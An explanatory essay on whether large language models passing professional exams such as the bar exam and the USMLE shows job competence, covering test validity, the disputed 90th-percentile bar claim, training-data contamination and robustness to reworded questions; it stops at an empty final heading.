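# The argument that AI passing professional exams does not show job competence

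## The exam results and the inference drawn from them

In 2023, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to pass professional exams, the tests people must pass to enter or advance in a profession. Many people concluded from the scores that the models could do the work of lawyers and doctors. Critics replied that a machine's score on an exam written for people does not support that conclusion. The dispute is about job competence, meaning the ability to do the tasks of a profession reliably, under the conditions in which they arise.

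### The results

The score that drew the most attention was GPT-4's result on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI reported when it released the model in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the result "around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which most US states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from a 200-question multiple-choice test (the MBE). The rest come from six half-hour essays (the MEE) and two 90-minute written tasks that test legal skills more than knowledge of the law (the MPT). GPT-4 scored 298. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

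The speed of the improvement was part of the news. Three months earlier, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), co-written by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz, had found that an earlier GPT model trailed human candidates by about 17 percent on the multiple-choice questions and fell short of a passing score. GPT-4's exact rank is disputed, and a recalculation cited in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) puts it at the 68th percentile of July test takers.

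The equivalent exam in medicine is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the official sample questions, excluding those with images, and had physicians mark the answers. The pass mark is about 60 percent. On the multiple-choice questions as printed, ChatGPT scored 55.8, 59.1 and 61.3 percent on the three Steps when answers the physicians judged indeterminate were left out. With those answers counted, the scores fall to 36.1, 56.9 and 55.7 percent, all below the pass mark. The paper's summary, "at or near the passing threshold", fits the first set of scores much better than the second.

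GPT-4's results were harder to dispute. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023), a team from Microsoft and OpenAI, tested it on practice material bought from the body that runs the exam. GPT-4 answered about 87 percent of the questions correctly when the prompt included five solved examples, and about 84 percent with none. GPT-3.5 got between 54 and 59 percent with the examples. Roughly one question in seven referred to an image, which the version of GPT-4 in the study could not process, but with the examples it still answered 70 to 80 percent of those questions correctly.

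In *Would ChatGPT Get a Wharton MBA?*, Christian Terwiesch graded ChatGPT's answers to the final exam in Operations Management, a core MBA course at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. He gave it a B to B-. It did very well on basic questions, including some based on case studies, but made large mistakes in sixth-grade arithmetic. The exam covers a single course and is not a licensing exam, but the press grouped it with the others. Semafor's *Here are all the academic exams ChatGPT has passed (and failed)* put medicine, law and business in one list.

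Some people took the exam scores as evidence that AI could do the job. Illinois Tech wrote in a 2023 press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, about a paper by Katz and others, that the pass proved an AI program can "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". In the same release, Katz himself talked about tools that lawyers should learn to use. Doctors went less far. Kung and colleagues reported that clinicians at AnsibleHealth, a virtual clinic for lung disease where Kung and several co-authors worked, had been inspired by the USMLE result to start trying ChatGPT on appeal letters to insurers and plain-language versions of radiology reports.

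The people who tested GPT-4 were more careful than the headline writers. In the same sentence that reported the bar exam score, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. Nori and colleagues wrote of a "large gap" between doing well on exams and successful use in clinics. They also thought the Step 3 results suggested that GPT-4 could contribute to clinical reasoning and daily medical work, which is a weaker claim than job competence.

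### What a score can be evidence for

Testing specialists treat this kind of problem as a question of validity, which an optician's letter chart can illustrate. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for the ability it is supposed to measure. For the chart, this means how well reading the bottom row indicates sharp sight. Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover all the important parts of that ability. The chart has low content validity because it leaves out color, night vision and the edges of the visual field. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance, such as whether the patient can read road signs from a moving car.

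A four-year-old who does not know the alphabet will fail a letter-chart eye test, but no optician would conclude that she is short-sighted. A man who has memorized the rows can pass with his eyes shut. The chart is good evidence about most adults' eyesight but close to worthless for these two people, so it makes little sense to call the chart itself valid or invalid. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) follows the standard view in the field that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and the use someone makes of it. A bar exam can therefore support conclusions about law graduates that it does not support about a language model, even if the exam has no flaws.

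Human candidates also have training and abilities that their exam scores don't measure. People who sit the bar exam have normally been through law school. Medical students take Step 1 after about two years of study and Step 2 after another year and a half to two years of clinical rotations, and Step 3 candidates have generally done at least six months of postgraduate training. They can all remember what a client told them last week, notice that a patient looks worse than the lab results suggest, or ask a colleague. Exams can leave out these ordinary abilities because human candidates can be relied on to have them.

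In *Overcoming Turing*, a 2023 essay from Stanford's legal technology center, Megan Ma and Mandal pointed out that nobody had used such exams alone to measure what a person can do. They added that many lawyers would call the bar exam "a far cry" from a test of whether someone can do good legal work.

### How well exams predict human work

Evidence on how well exam scores predict a person's later work is mixed, and it differs between law and medicine. If the scores were very accurate predictors for people, they would at least be a natural starting point for assessing AI.

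The main study for law comes from Nevada. Scott and colleagues contacted the 1,414 lawyers who had sat the state's bar exam between 2014 and February 2020 and joined its bar, and 524 took part. Supervisors, peers and judges rated them on 26 lawyering skills, using scales that Berkeley professors Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck had developed from research with law school alumni. The lawyers also rated themselves on five of the skills. The researchers compared the ratings with each lawyer's first bar exam result, adjusting for age, gender, race and time since the exam.

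The relationship between exam scores and ratings was positive but small. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with ratings about 4 percent higher from judges, 2 percent higher from supervisors, and no higher from peers. On the five-point scale used, 4 percent is a fifth of a point. By itself, the first-time score explained no more than 12 percent of the variation in any group's ratings, a correlation of at most about 0.35. Of the 84 participants who had failed at the first attempt, roughly half got ratings at or above the average.

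The design probably hides some of the exam's value. Everyone in the sample had eventually passed, so the study could not follow the people who never passed, whom the exam exists to keep out. The lawyers also nominated their own raters. Nearly all the ratings fell between three and five, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Even so, the results do not show that a high bar score makes a good lawyer. David Faigman and Richard Trachok, who co-wrote the study, called the relationship between MBE scores and ratings "negligible, although positive" in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023). They also described law as the only profession or trade in the country that requires no training or apprenticeship before practice. Nevada has since acted on this. UC Law SF (2025), where Faigman is dean, reported that the state's supreme court had adopted a new licensing system, effective February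 2027, which drops the MBE and requires 60 hours of supervised practice.

Medical exams are better predictors of job performance. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), John Norcini and colleagues studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. The attending doctors were 2,525 graduates of foreign medical schools who had taken the Step 2 knowledge exam. After adjustment for severity of illness and differences between doctors and hospitals, each additional standard deviation in exam score (about 20 points) was associated with a 4 percent lower risk of death in hospital.

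Norcini and a later team repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2023), using 196,881 hospital stays for five common conditions, 1,765 family doctors and general internists, and a score that combined all three Steps. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.51 percent lower odds of death in hospital (an odds ratio of 0.94, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.90 to 0.99). In a group where 50 in 1,000 patients would otherwise die, that is about 47 deaths. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presented the finding as further evidence that the program's exams assess competencies essential to patient care. The researchers worked from hospital records and did not assign patients to doctors at random. Some other difference between high and low scorers may therefore account for part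 of the effect, but a link to deaths is still stronger evidence than a colleague's opinion.

USMLE scores predict a doctor's later work to some extent, and bar scores predict a lawyer's less well. But all of these estimates compare trained, licensed people with one another, so they measure what extra points add among people who already have the degree, the training and ordinary abilities. A language model has a score without that background, and none of the three studies can show how well a score predicts job performance on its own.

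### The inference in four premises

Hardly anyone in 2023 wrote out the full reasoning from "it passed" to "it can do the job". To get from one to the other, four things have to be true:

1. The score is accurate, and so is the comparison with human test-takers.
2. The model's answers came from ability and not from recall of questions it had met in training.
3. In a machine, that ability brings with it the other abilities that it brings in a person.
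4. The exam covers what the job requires.

Most of this needs no argument for a human candidate. Examiners mark every script by the same rules and keep live questions secret, and a person who has finished the training has the other abilities. The exam's coverage is a weakness even for people, as the Nevada results suggest, but the degree and any supervised practice partly make up for it.

Each premise needs its own evidence when the candidate is a machine. Researchers usually run the exams themselves on published or purchased practice questions. *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, by Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, considers how far results on such questions generalize to a real sitting. A system trained on a large part of the internet may also be recalling answers. Researchers may test only part of an exam that itself may cover only part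 of the job. Nori and colleagues, for example, left out the 13 computer simulations in Step 3, in which candidates manage a patient's care as the case develops.

The premise about other abilities is the least familiar because it hardly ever comes up with people, but OpenAI's own results are a reason to take it seriously. GPT-4 scored around the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a high-school English literature exam. The two exams differ in format and in who takes them, which may explain some of the gap. But a person with the first result would very rarely get the second, and predicting GPT-4's literature score from its GRE score, as one reasonably would for a student, would have given a badly wrong answer.

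The four premises together give good reason to believe the conclusion. If any of them is false, the exam no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

The best-known statement of the objection is *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the same month GPT-4 came out. They argued that language models solve problems differently from people, so exam results reveal very little about how a model will handle the problems that come up in professional work. They pointed out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

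They saw two problems with the scores. One was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close variants of them. They had signs of it from programming contests but said they could not be certain about the professional exams. The other problem, which they considered deeper, would remain even if OpenAI had kept every exam question out of the training data. A model that has read an enormous number of similar questions can answer correctly with much shallower reasoning than a candidate needs, so its correct answers are weaker evidence of the reasoning a candidate would later use at work. They credited the linguist Emily Bender with the general point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when the test-taker is a bot. They also objected that professional exams, the bar exam above all, reward knowledge of the subject over practical skill,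 and so "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at".

This covers three of the four premises. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the reported 90th percentile figure without examining it. Instead of relying on exams, they wanted researchers to measure how well models do real professional tasks and, above all, to study professionals using AI tools in their jobs.

The conclusion of the argument is that passing an exam is insufficient evidence that a machine is competent at a job. A given model may still be able to do the job, and its score still has some value, since a system that went from failing the bar exam to passing it within months had clearly become better at something, and legal knowledge is part of legal work. Narayanan and Kapoor went further at one point and called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched", on the grounds that automation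 had eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, that of elevator operator. That is a prediction about employment, and it needs separate support. Good results on real legal or medical work would count against the prediction but would not weaken the objection to using exam scores as proof.

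## Whether GPT-4 beat 90 percent of bar exam takers

An exam result can be evidence of job competence only if the score is accurate and the comparison with human test-takers is fair. GPT-4's bar exam score has held up fairly well, but the claim that it beat 90 percent of test-takers has not.

### The score

The score came from *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, the paper described in Illinois Tech's press release. The law professors Katz and Michael Bommarito wrote it with two people from the legal AI company Casetext. They posted a draft in March 2023 and published the final version in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in April 2024.

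"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" reports GPT-4's results on all three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes human candidates twelve hours over two days. The multiple-choice Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) is worth 200 of the 400 points, the Multistate Essay Examination 120, and the Multistate Performance Test 80. In a performance test task, the candidate gets a case file and a small library of legal materials and must use only those, even where they contradict real law. In general no part has its own minimum, so a strong MBE score can make up for weak essays. Pass marks range from 260 to 273 depending on the state, and 270 is the most common.

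GPT-4 scored 157 on the MBE, 84 on the MEE and 56 on the MPT, for a total of 297. OpenAI's report gives 298, with about 158 for multiple choice and 140 for written work, but the one-point difference has no practical effect. GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the MBE questions correctly, compared with an average of 68 percent for students. Its best subject was contracts (88 percent) and its worst was civil procedure (61 percent), also the students' worst. Its average mark on both written parts was 4.2 out of 6, and most states treat a 4 as a pass.

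### Where the 90th percentile came from

The UBE has no official percentiles. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, does not release them, and states mostly publish pass rates, since a candidate's rank does not affect licensing. Illinois, however, published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until it switched to the UBE in July 2019, and people have used those charts for rough conversions ever since.

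OpenAI's technical report attributes its percentiles to official score distributions, but none of the sources it lists covers the Uniform Bar Exam. The draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned the rank only in a footnote, which put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on a chart from "a recent exam administration". Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified it as the chart for Illinois's February 2019 exam. By then, ABA Journal had put the rank in a headline, *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Katz has posts at Illinois Tech and at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg. Illinois Tech attached the 90th percentile to a score of "75 percent on the bar exam", which is the multiple-choice result alone. Bucerius's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper* put the same 75 percent in the top 15 percent.

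The same score ranks higher on a February chart than on a July one because people who fail in July retake the exam in February. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. Repeaters do much worse. On the state's February 2023 exam, 35 percent of them passed, compared with 62 percent of first-timers. On the 2019 chart, the median February candidate scored about 264, which would fail in most UBE states, while the median July candidate scored about 282. A score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in February and the 70th in July.

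### Martínez's recalculation

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) is the fullest check of the 90 percent claim. One reason to doubt the claim was the size of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. It gained 80 percentile points on the bar exam but only 40 on the LSAT, the law school admissions test. It gained none on the GRE's writing section, although half of the bar exam is writing.

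He compared GPT-4's score with four groups of people. These are the percentiles he got:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers (Illinois) | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The two Illinois rows come from published charts. Even in July, about 23 percent of takers nationally are repeaters, so Martínez estimated the other two rows himself.

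The average MBE score for first-timers is 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same average and spread, so the average total should be about twice that, or 287.6. Nobody publishes the spread of first-timers' totals. Martínez inferred it from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate, on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). On such a curve, one known percentile is enough to fix the standard deviation:

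standard deviation = (score − mean) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between a score and the mean, and it can be calculated from the score's percentile. In his results, a score of 270 is at about the 31st percentile, so z is about −0.5. Since 270 is 17.6 points below the mean, the standard deviation is about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at about the 62nd percentile.

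For the comparison with people who passed, imagine 100 first-timers. With the pass mark at 270, 31 of them fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 beats 62 of the 100, but 31 of those are the people who failed, so it beats only 31 of the 69 who passed:

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 0.45

Martínez's abstract gives this last figure as the 48th percentile, but his tables and results give the 45th. The abstract of his 2023 working paper also has the 48th, alongside the 63rd for first-timers, so the 48th is probably left over from an earlier calculation.

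The figure for people who passed depends heavily on the inferred spread of scores. Katz and colleagues say that roughly one in five candidates fails the first time. If only one in five scored below 270, the standard deviation would be about 21, and GPT-4 would be at the 69th percentile of first-timers and the 61st of those who passed. This assumption favors GPT-4, because some states pass people with scores below 270, but it still leaves the model well short of the 90th percentile.

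The 15th percentile for written work is also less precise than it looks. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam. He grants that this is implausible, since a good MBE score can make up for a weak written one, but expects the errors on the two halves of the exam to cancel out. They don't, because both put GPT-4 too low. About 58 of every 100 first-timers wrote better answers than GPT-4, and the 15th percentile is right only if all of them passed. Some must have failed because of their multiple-choice scores, so GPT-4 ranked somewhat higher among those who passed, though still below average.

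### The reply from Katz and Bommarito

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had set law students back.

Neither reason justifies using the February chart. The July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic, as it is from 2018. Harsh marking could in principle have lowered GPT-4's score, but the 90th percentile on the July chart was about 320. To reach it, GPT-4 would have needed 22 more points on its written work, which means an average mark of about 4.9 out of 6 instead of 4.2.

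Katz and Bommarito also promised that the final version of their paper would correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding". Its main text gives no percentile for the whole exam. It compares GPT-4 with the pass marks and with the average student's multiple-choice score, and mentions a "high MBE percentile" without a number. The reference list includes Martínez's working paper. Katz and Bommarito never withdrew the 90th percentile claim, but in the published version they base their case for GPT-4's success on the fact that it passed.

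### Whether the score itself was right

Martínez also checked GPT-4's score of 298. He bought the same kind of official practice questions and ran the multiple-choice test 50 times, varying the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. GPT-4 got 75.6 percent right, close to the original 75.7 percent.

Bigger changes to the prompt did affect accuracy. It fell to 70.9 percent when Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question", and rose to 79.5 percent when he added sample questions with explained answers. Those results correspond to scaled scores of 150 and 164, or the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test takers. A language model's percentile therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

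GPT-4's score on the written half of the exam is less well supported. A law professor and a practicing attorney who co-wrote the paper marked the answers and agreed on the scores between themselves. Official graders are trained in bar exam grading, use a detailed point sheet for each question, and first mark 30 practice essays blind to check that they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland had published without their marks. The two markers also knew whose work they were marking. Other lawyers who were sent samples gave marks that were as high or higher, but Martínez points out that they apparently had no official rubric or training either.

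Katz and colleagues also departed from real exam conditions by giving GPT-4 the parts of each essay question one at a time, lightly reworded, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. They also seem to have converted its marks into points by simple proportion, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70 percent and GPT-4 received exactly 70 percent of the written points. A real exam instead adjusts written scores to match the spread of MBE scores. Without knowing how other candidates did on the same essays, it is hard to say whether its written score of 140 is too high or too low.

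A modest error in GPT-4's written score would change its ranking a lot. Martínez estimates that scoring nine points lower on the written half would put it at the 24th percentile of first-timers on that half. Such an error is much less likely to affect whether GPT-4 passed, and Martínez accepts that it did. With 158 on multiple choice, it needed only 112 on the written half, an average mark of about 3.4, to reach 270.

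### Later models

GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models do far better on multiple choice. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reported a test on what appears to be the same NCBE practice exam that Katz and colleagues used. ChatGPT 5.2 answered 187 of the 200 questions correctly, or 93.5 percent, compared with the 79.5 percent that put GPT-4 at the 87th percentile of first-time takers. Descrybe, the company behind the test, was promoting its own legal model, which answered all 200 correctly. It did publish its method so that others could repeat the test.

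Small models can still score below people. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper about a small open model for Japanese law, reports that the model's general-purpose base, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 88 out of 175 on the multiple-choice part of Japan's 2026 bar exam. The base model scored 104 with retrieval, which lets a model look up documents as it answers. Human candidates averaged 118.1, and successful candidates averaged 126.2.

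On written exams, the leading models' results are good but more mixed. Law professors at the University of Maryland have given models their own final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), GPT-4-turbo's grades ranged from B+ to D, and OpenAI's o3 later earned three A+s. A year later, GPT-5.5's grades on eight exams ranged from A+ to B+, results the professors called "far short of superhuman" in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

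*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30 on essays from the Thai bar exam, tying with the second-best of 42 students. The weakest of the eight models scored 8. The paper reports that only two models reached the pass mark of 15, although it also gives GPT-5.4 Pro a 16. Fifteen of the students passed.

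### What the correction settles

GPT-4 passed the bar exam and probably did better than most first-time candidates, but it did not beat 90 percent of them. There is no longer serious doubt that the leading models of 2026 rank high on the exam's multiple-choice section, the MBE.

The correction doesn't settle what a percentile rank shows about the ability to do legal work. Even among people, a score well above the pass mark may mean little. Martínez told Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, that someone who needs a seven-minute mile to pass a military fitness test has little reason to train for a faster one. He also argues that if the UBE is a valid measure of lawyers' competence, GPT-4 was much less competent than people had assumed. But he doubts that the exam is a valid measure for people or machines. If it isn't, neither the 90th percentile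 nor the 45th proves how good a lawyer GPT-4 would have been.

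## Whether a correct answer means the same in a machine as in a person

An accurate exam score does not show how a model arrived at its answers. The score is evidence of job competence only if the answers came from ability rather than recall, and if that ability comes with the same other abilities in the model as it does in a person.

### Recall and ability

Here is an invented question of the kind that bar exams ask:

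> Hale offered by letter to sell Pike a boat for $9,500. Pike mailed an acceptance on June 6. Hale sold the boat to Voss on June 7. Can Pike recover from Hale?

Hale and Pike already had a contract because, under the traditional rule, an acceptance takes effect when the buyer mails it.

A model could correctly answer an exam question about contract formation in three ways. Its training data may have included that exact question with the answer. The data may instead have included the same problem with different names and a different price, so that the model only had to reuse the answer. Or the model may have a general grasp of how contracts form, which would also help with a client whose acceptance went to an old email address. A lawyer needs this general grasp, but the model gets the same mark in all three cases.

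Law students practice on old questions too, and many would recognize this one. But a student can memorize only a tiny share of the published writing on contract law and has to work out the rest, while a model's training data may include a close match for nearly everything on the exam.

### Signs of recall in GPT-4

The clearest evidence that GPT-4 recalled answers comes from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. In their AI Snake Oil post, Narayanan and Kapoor described a test by the programmer Horace He, in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Nearly all of GPT-4's training data predates the end of September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different points in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12.

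Easy problems do not become much harder within a week, so exposure during training is by far the most likely explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor also gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, and it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have stored the link.

These results concern code. Narayanan and Kapoor thought OpenAI's other tests were probably contaminated, but they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date, so they could not repeat the experiment on them.

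### OpenAI's check for contamination

OpenAI looked for exam questions in its training data. It removed everything except letters and numbers from both, then picked three random 50-character stretches from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training data, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions.

Changed names and numbers are enough to defeat this method. Suppose the training data contains an older version of the boat question:

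> Reed offered by letter to sell Shaw a boat for $8,000. Shaw mailed an acceptance on May 2. Reed sold the boat to Cole on May 3. Can Shaw recover from Reed?

With spaces and symbols removed, the longest stretch the two versions share is "offeredbylettertosell", which has 21 characters. Any 50-character sample from the exam question will therefore include a changed name, price or date. OpenAI would have found no match, whichever three samples it drew, and counted the question as clean. But a model that had stored the answer about Reed and Shaw would need very little legal reasoning to answer the question about Hale and Pike.

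Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" and suggested measuring the distance between embeddings instead. An embedding turns a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. This would probably catch the boat question, but someone would have to decide how similar is too similar, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that there is no objective answer. In their view, any two bar exam questions are in a sense more alike than either is to a lawyer's real work, so training on any exam questions could make a model look more useful than it is.

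OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored about the same on questions flagged as appearing in its training data as on the rest. This is some evidence that exact copies did not inflate its scores. It is little evidence about close variants, because the unflagged questions may include many of them.

### Evidence against recall on the professional exams

The medical results are harder to attribute to recall. Nori and colleagues bought USMLE questions that were behind a paywall and tested whether GPT-4 could reproduce them. They prompted the model for near-exact copies and measured how closely its output matched the original text. GPT-4 produced a 99 percent match 17 percent of the time on SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading comprehension questions, but never reached even a 50 percent match on the USMLE questions.

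The SQuAD 2.0 result shows that the method can detect memorized text. Nobody knows how often it misses such text, as Nori and colleagues acknowledged, and it was not designed to detect close variants. But their other scores are also evidence against recall. GPT-4 scored 87 percent on the paywalled questions but only 79 to 81 percent on the US part of MedQA, a public collection from unofficial sources. If it had mostly been recalling text from the web, it should have scored higher on the public questions, unless those were harder to begin with.

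The two halves of the bar exam need separate treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that GPT-4 had probably taken a new exam, because OpenAI mentioned help from Casetext and from CodeX, Stanford's legal technology center. That was a reasonable guess about the written half, since Katz and colleagues took those questions from the July 2022 bar exam, about ten months after GPT-4's main training data ends. The multiple-choice questions were not new. They came from official practice material that is sold to the public, which keeps them off most public web pages but does not stop buyers from copying or discussing them. GPT-4 also ranked higher against people on the multiple-choice half. Recall may account for some of that difference, though essays could also be harder for it.

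Even an unpublished question may closely resemble material online. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) raised this possibility about a university exam whose questions had much the same structure as material on the web.

### How much of a benchmark score is memory

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) made a more recent attempt to measure memorization. They examined six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, using 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice benchmark. They sampled nine questions from each of its 57 subjects, which include professional law and medicine.

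Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for each question and counted it as contaminated if the results contained the exact answer and more than 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. They found that 13.8 percent of all questions and 12.7 percent of those in professional subjects were contaminated. Finding a question online does not show that a model has memorized it. The researchers estimate that contamination added about four percentage points to scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, without comparing the models' accuracy on contaminated and clean questions.

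In another experiment, they hid either a wrong answer option or a long word in the question and asked the models to fill the gap. On average, the models recovered the exact word or at least half of the hidden option for 72.5 percent of the questions. They treat this as a sign of memorization, but many gaps are easy to guess. If three of the options are the left atrium, the right atrium and the left ventricle, anyone who knows the heart can supply the fourth. Five of the six models reproduced between 13 and 21 percent of the hidden options word for word, which is stronger evidence, though some of those will be good guesses too. The study makes it likely that models have memorized some MMLU questions, but it doesn't reliably measure how much this raises their scores.

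Fresh exams are a better test. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 839 questions from four Spanish exams of January 2026, which rank candidates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for 12 configurations in all. The best configuration answered 94.8 percent correctly. Average candidates got 65 percent in medicine, 61 percent in pharmacy and 56 percent in nursing.

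All of these models came out before the exams took place, so they are very unlikely to have trained on the exact questions. García-Hidalgo and colleagues caution that they did not test for contamination and that the models may have seen related questions from earlier years. Still, recall of exact questions no longer plausibly explains leading models' high scores. AI has also solved problems that had no known answer to recall. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) discusses one, the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which a model solved by combining two parts of mathematics in a new way.

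The premise about recall is therefore doubtful for some of the 2023 results and much safer for exams written after a model's training ends. To rule out close variants of questions in the training data, examiners also have to change the problem itself, not just the names and numbers.

### Mitchell's reworded question

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has done the most to develop the objection about other abilities. She set it out in a blog post in February 2023 and in the journal *Science* that July. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) pointed out that examiners assume a person who answers a question correctly can also answer a very similar one, but that this assumption does not always hold for AI. She was describing robustness, which means giving the right answer again when a question is reworded but tests the same concept.

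Mitchell's example came from the Wharton exam that Terwiesch gave to ChatGPT, on which he awarded some of the answers an A+. Knowledge at Wharton's *ChatGPT Passed an MBA Exam. What's Next?* describes one about finding the bottleneck at an iron ore factory, the slowest step, which limits the whole plant's output. Mitchell rewrote one of the A+ questions to test the same concept in a different scenario, and ChatGPT gave an incoherent answer.

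A person who understood the original question would be unlikely to fail the reworded version so badly. But this was one rewording of one question, and the model also made serious arithmetic mistakes on the same exam. The result shows that an A+ answer from ChatGPT could be fragile, but not how often such answers were.

GPT-4 came out a month after Mitchell's post. In a comment on the AI Snake Oil article, a reader reported giving GPT-4 the same prompt several times and getting the correct answer every time. If so, GPT-4 did not share this failure, and anyone who cited the failure as a permanent limit of language models was wrong. But the reader's trials were brief, and one prompt cannot show that GPT-4 was robust in general. Mitchell reported that GPT-4 "failed badly" on a variant of a physical reasoning test that Microsoft researchers had used to argue for its general intelligence.

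In March 2023, Mitchell said in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088* that the exam results of GPT-4, the better model, were amazing but that her concerns still applied. Outside researchers could not check the results properly because they had neither the version of the model OpenAI had tested nor the exact test material.

Mitchell's host, Jim Rutt, had given ChatGPT a vocabulary test that psychologists use as a rough measure of intelligence. It answered 38 of the 45 questions correctly, which corresponds to an IQ of 119. Mitchell replied that vocabulary was an ideal task for a language model. In people, a large vocabulary tends to go with general intelligence. She doubted that this holds for machines, though it is an empirical question. It is likewise an empirical question whether a machine that scores well on the bar exam has a lawyer's other abilities.

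### Larger tests of robustness

Later researchers tested rewording on more questions. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reported a study of 11 models in which changing the order of the answer options on a benchmark like MMLU could affect performance.

Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 MMLU questions. One was a paraphrase, and the other referred to the question's subjects indirectly, for example by describing a person or event without the name. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5 percent on the originals to 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate of the six, lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions.

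The experiment has several weaknesses. GPT-4o, which rewrote the questions, scored no lower on the new versions and nearly nine points higher on its paraphrases, so the rewriting may have favored it. No people took the new versions, and an indirect description can make a question harder for anyone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29 percent on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected its answers.

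The paper also reports a drop of 19.8 points for law, its most striking result for professional exams. But the average drop is 11.5 points when calculated from its results by subject and 7.0 when calculated from its results by model. These averages should be almost the same, because the subjects had roughly equal numbers of questions. At least some of the results by subject are probably wrong, so the figure for law is weak evidence.

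These tests show that several models of 2024 and 2025 were sensitive to wording, but not that the leading models of late 2026 are. In 2026, Mitchell focused more on method than on any particular failure. She told Quanta Magazine that researchers should test models on novel variations of each question, run control experiments and study the errors. She distinguishes performance from competence. A student who has memorized a textbook problem can perform without being competent, and a slightly different problem will reveal this. She also finds it hard to say what would count as transfer to a new area, now that companies train models on almost everything people have written about fields like mathematics, though she accepts that models can be creative in such fields.

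### Right answers without the skill

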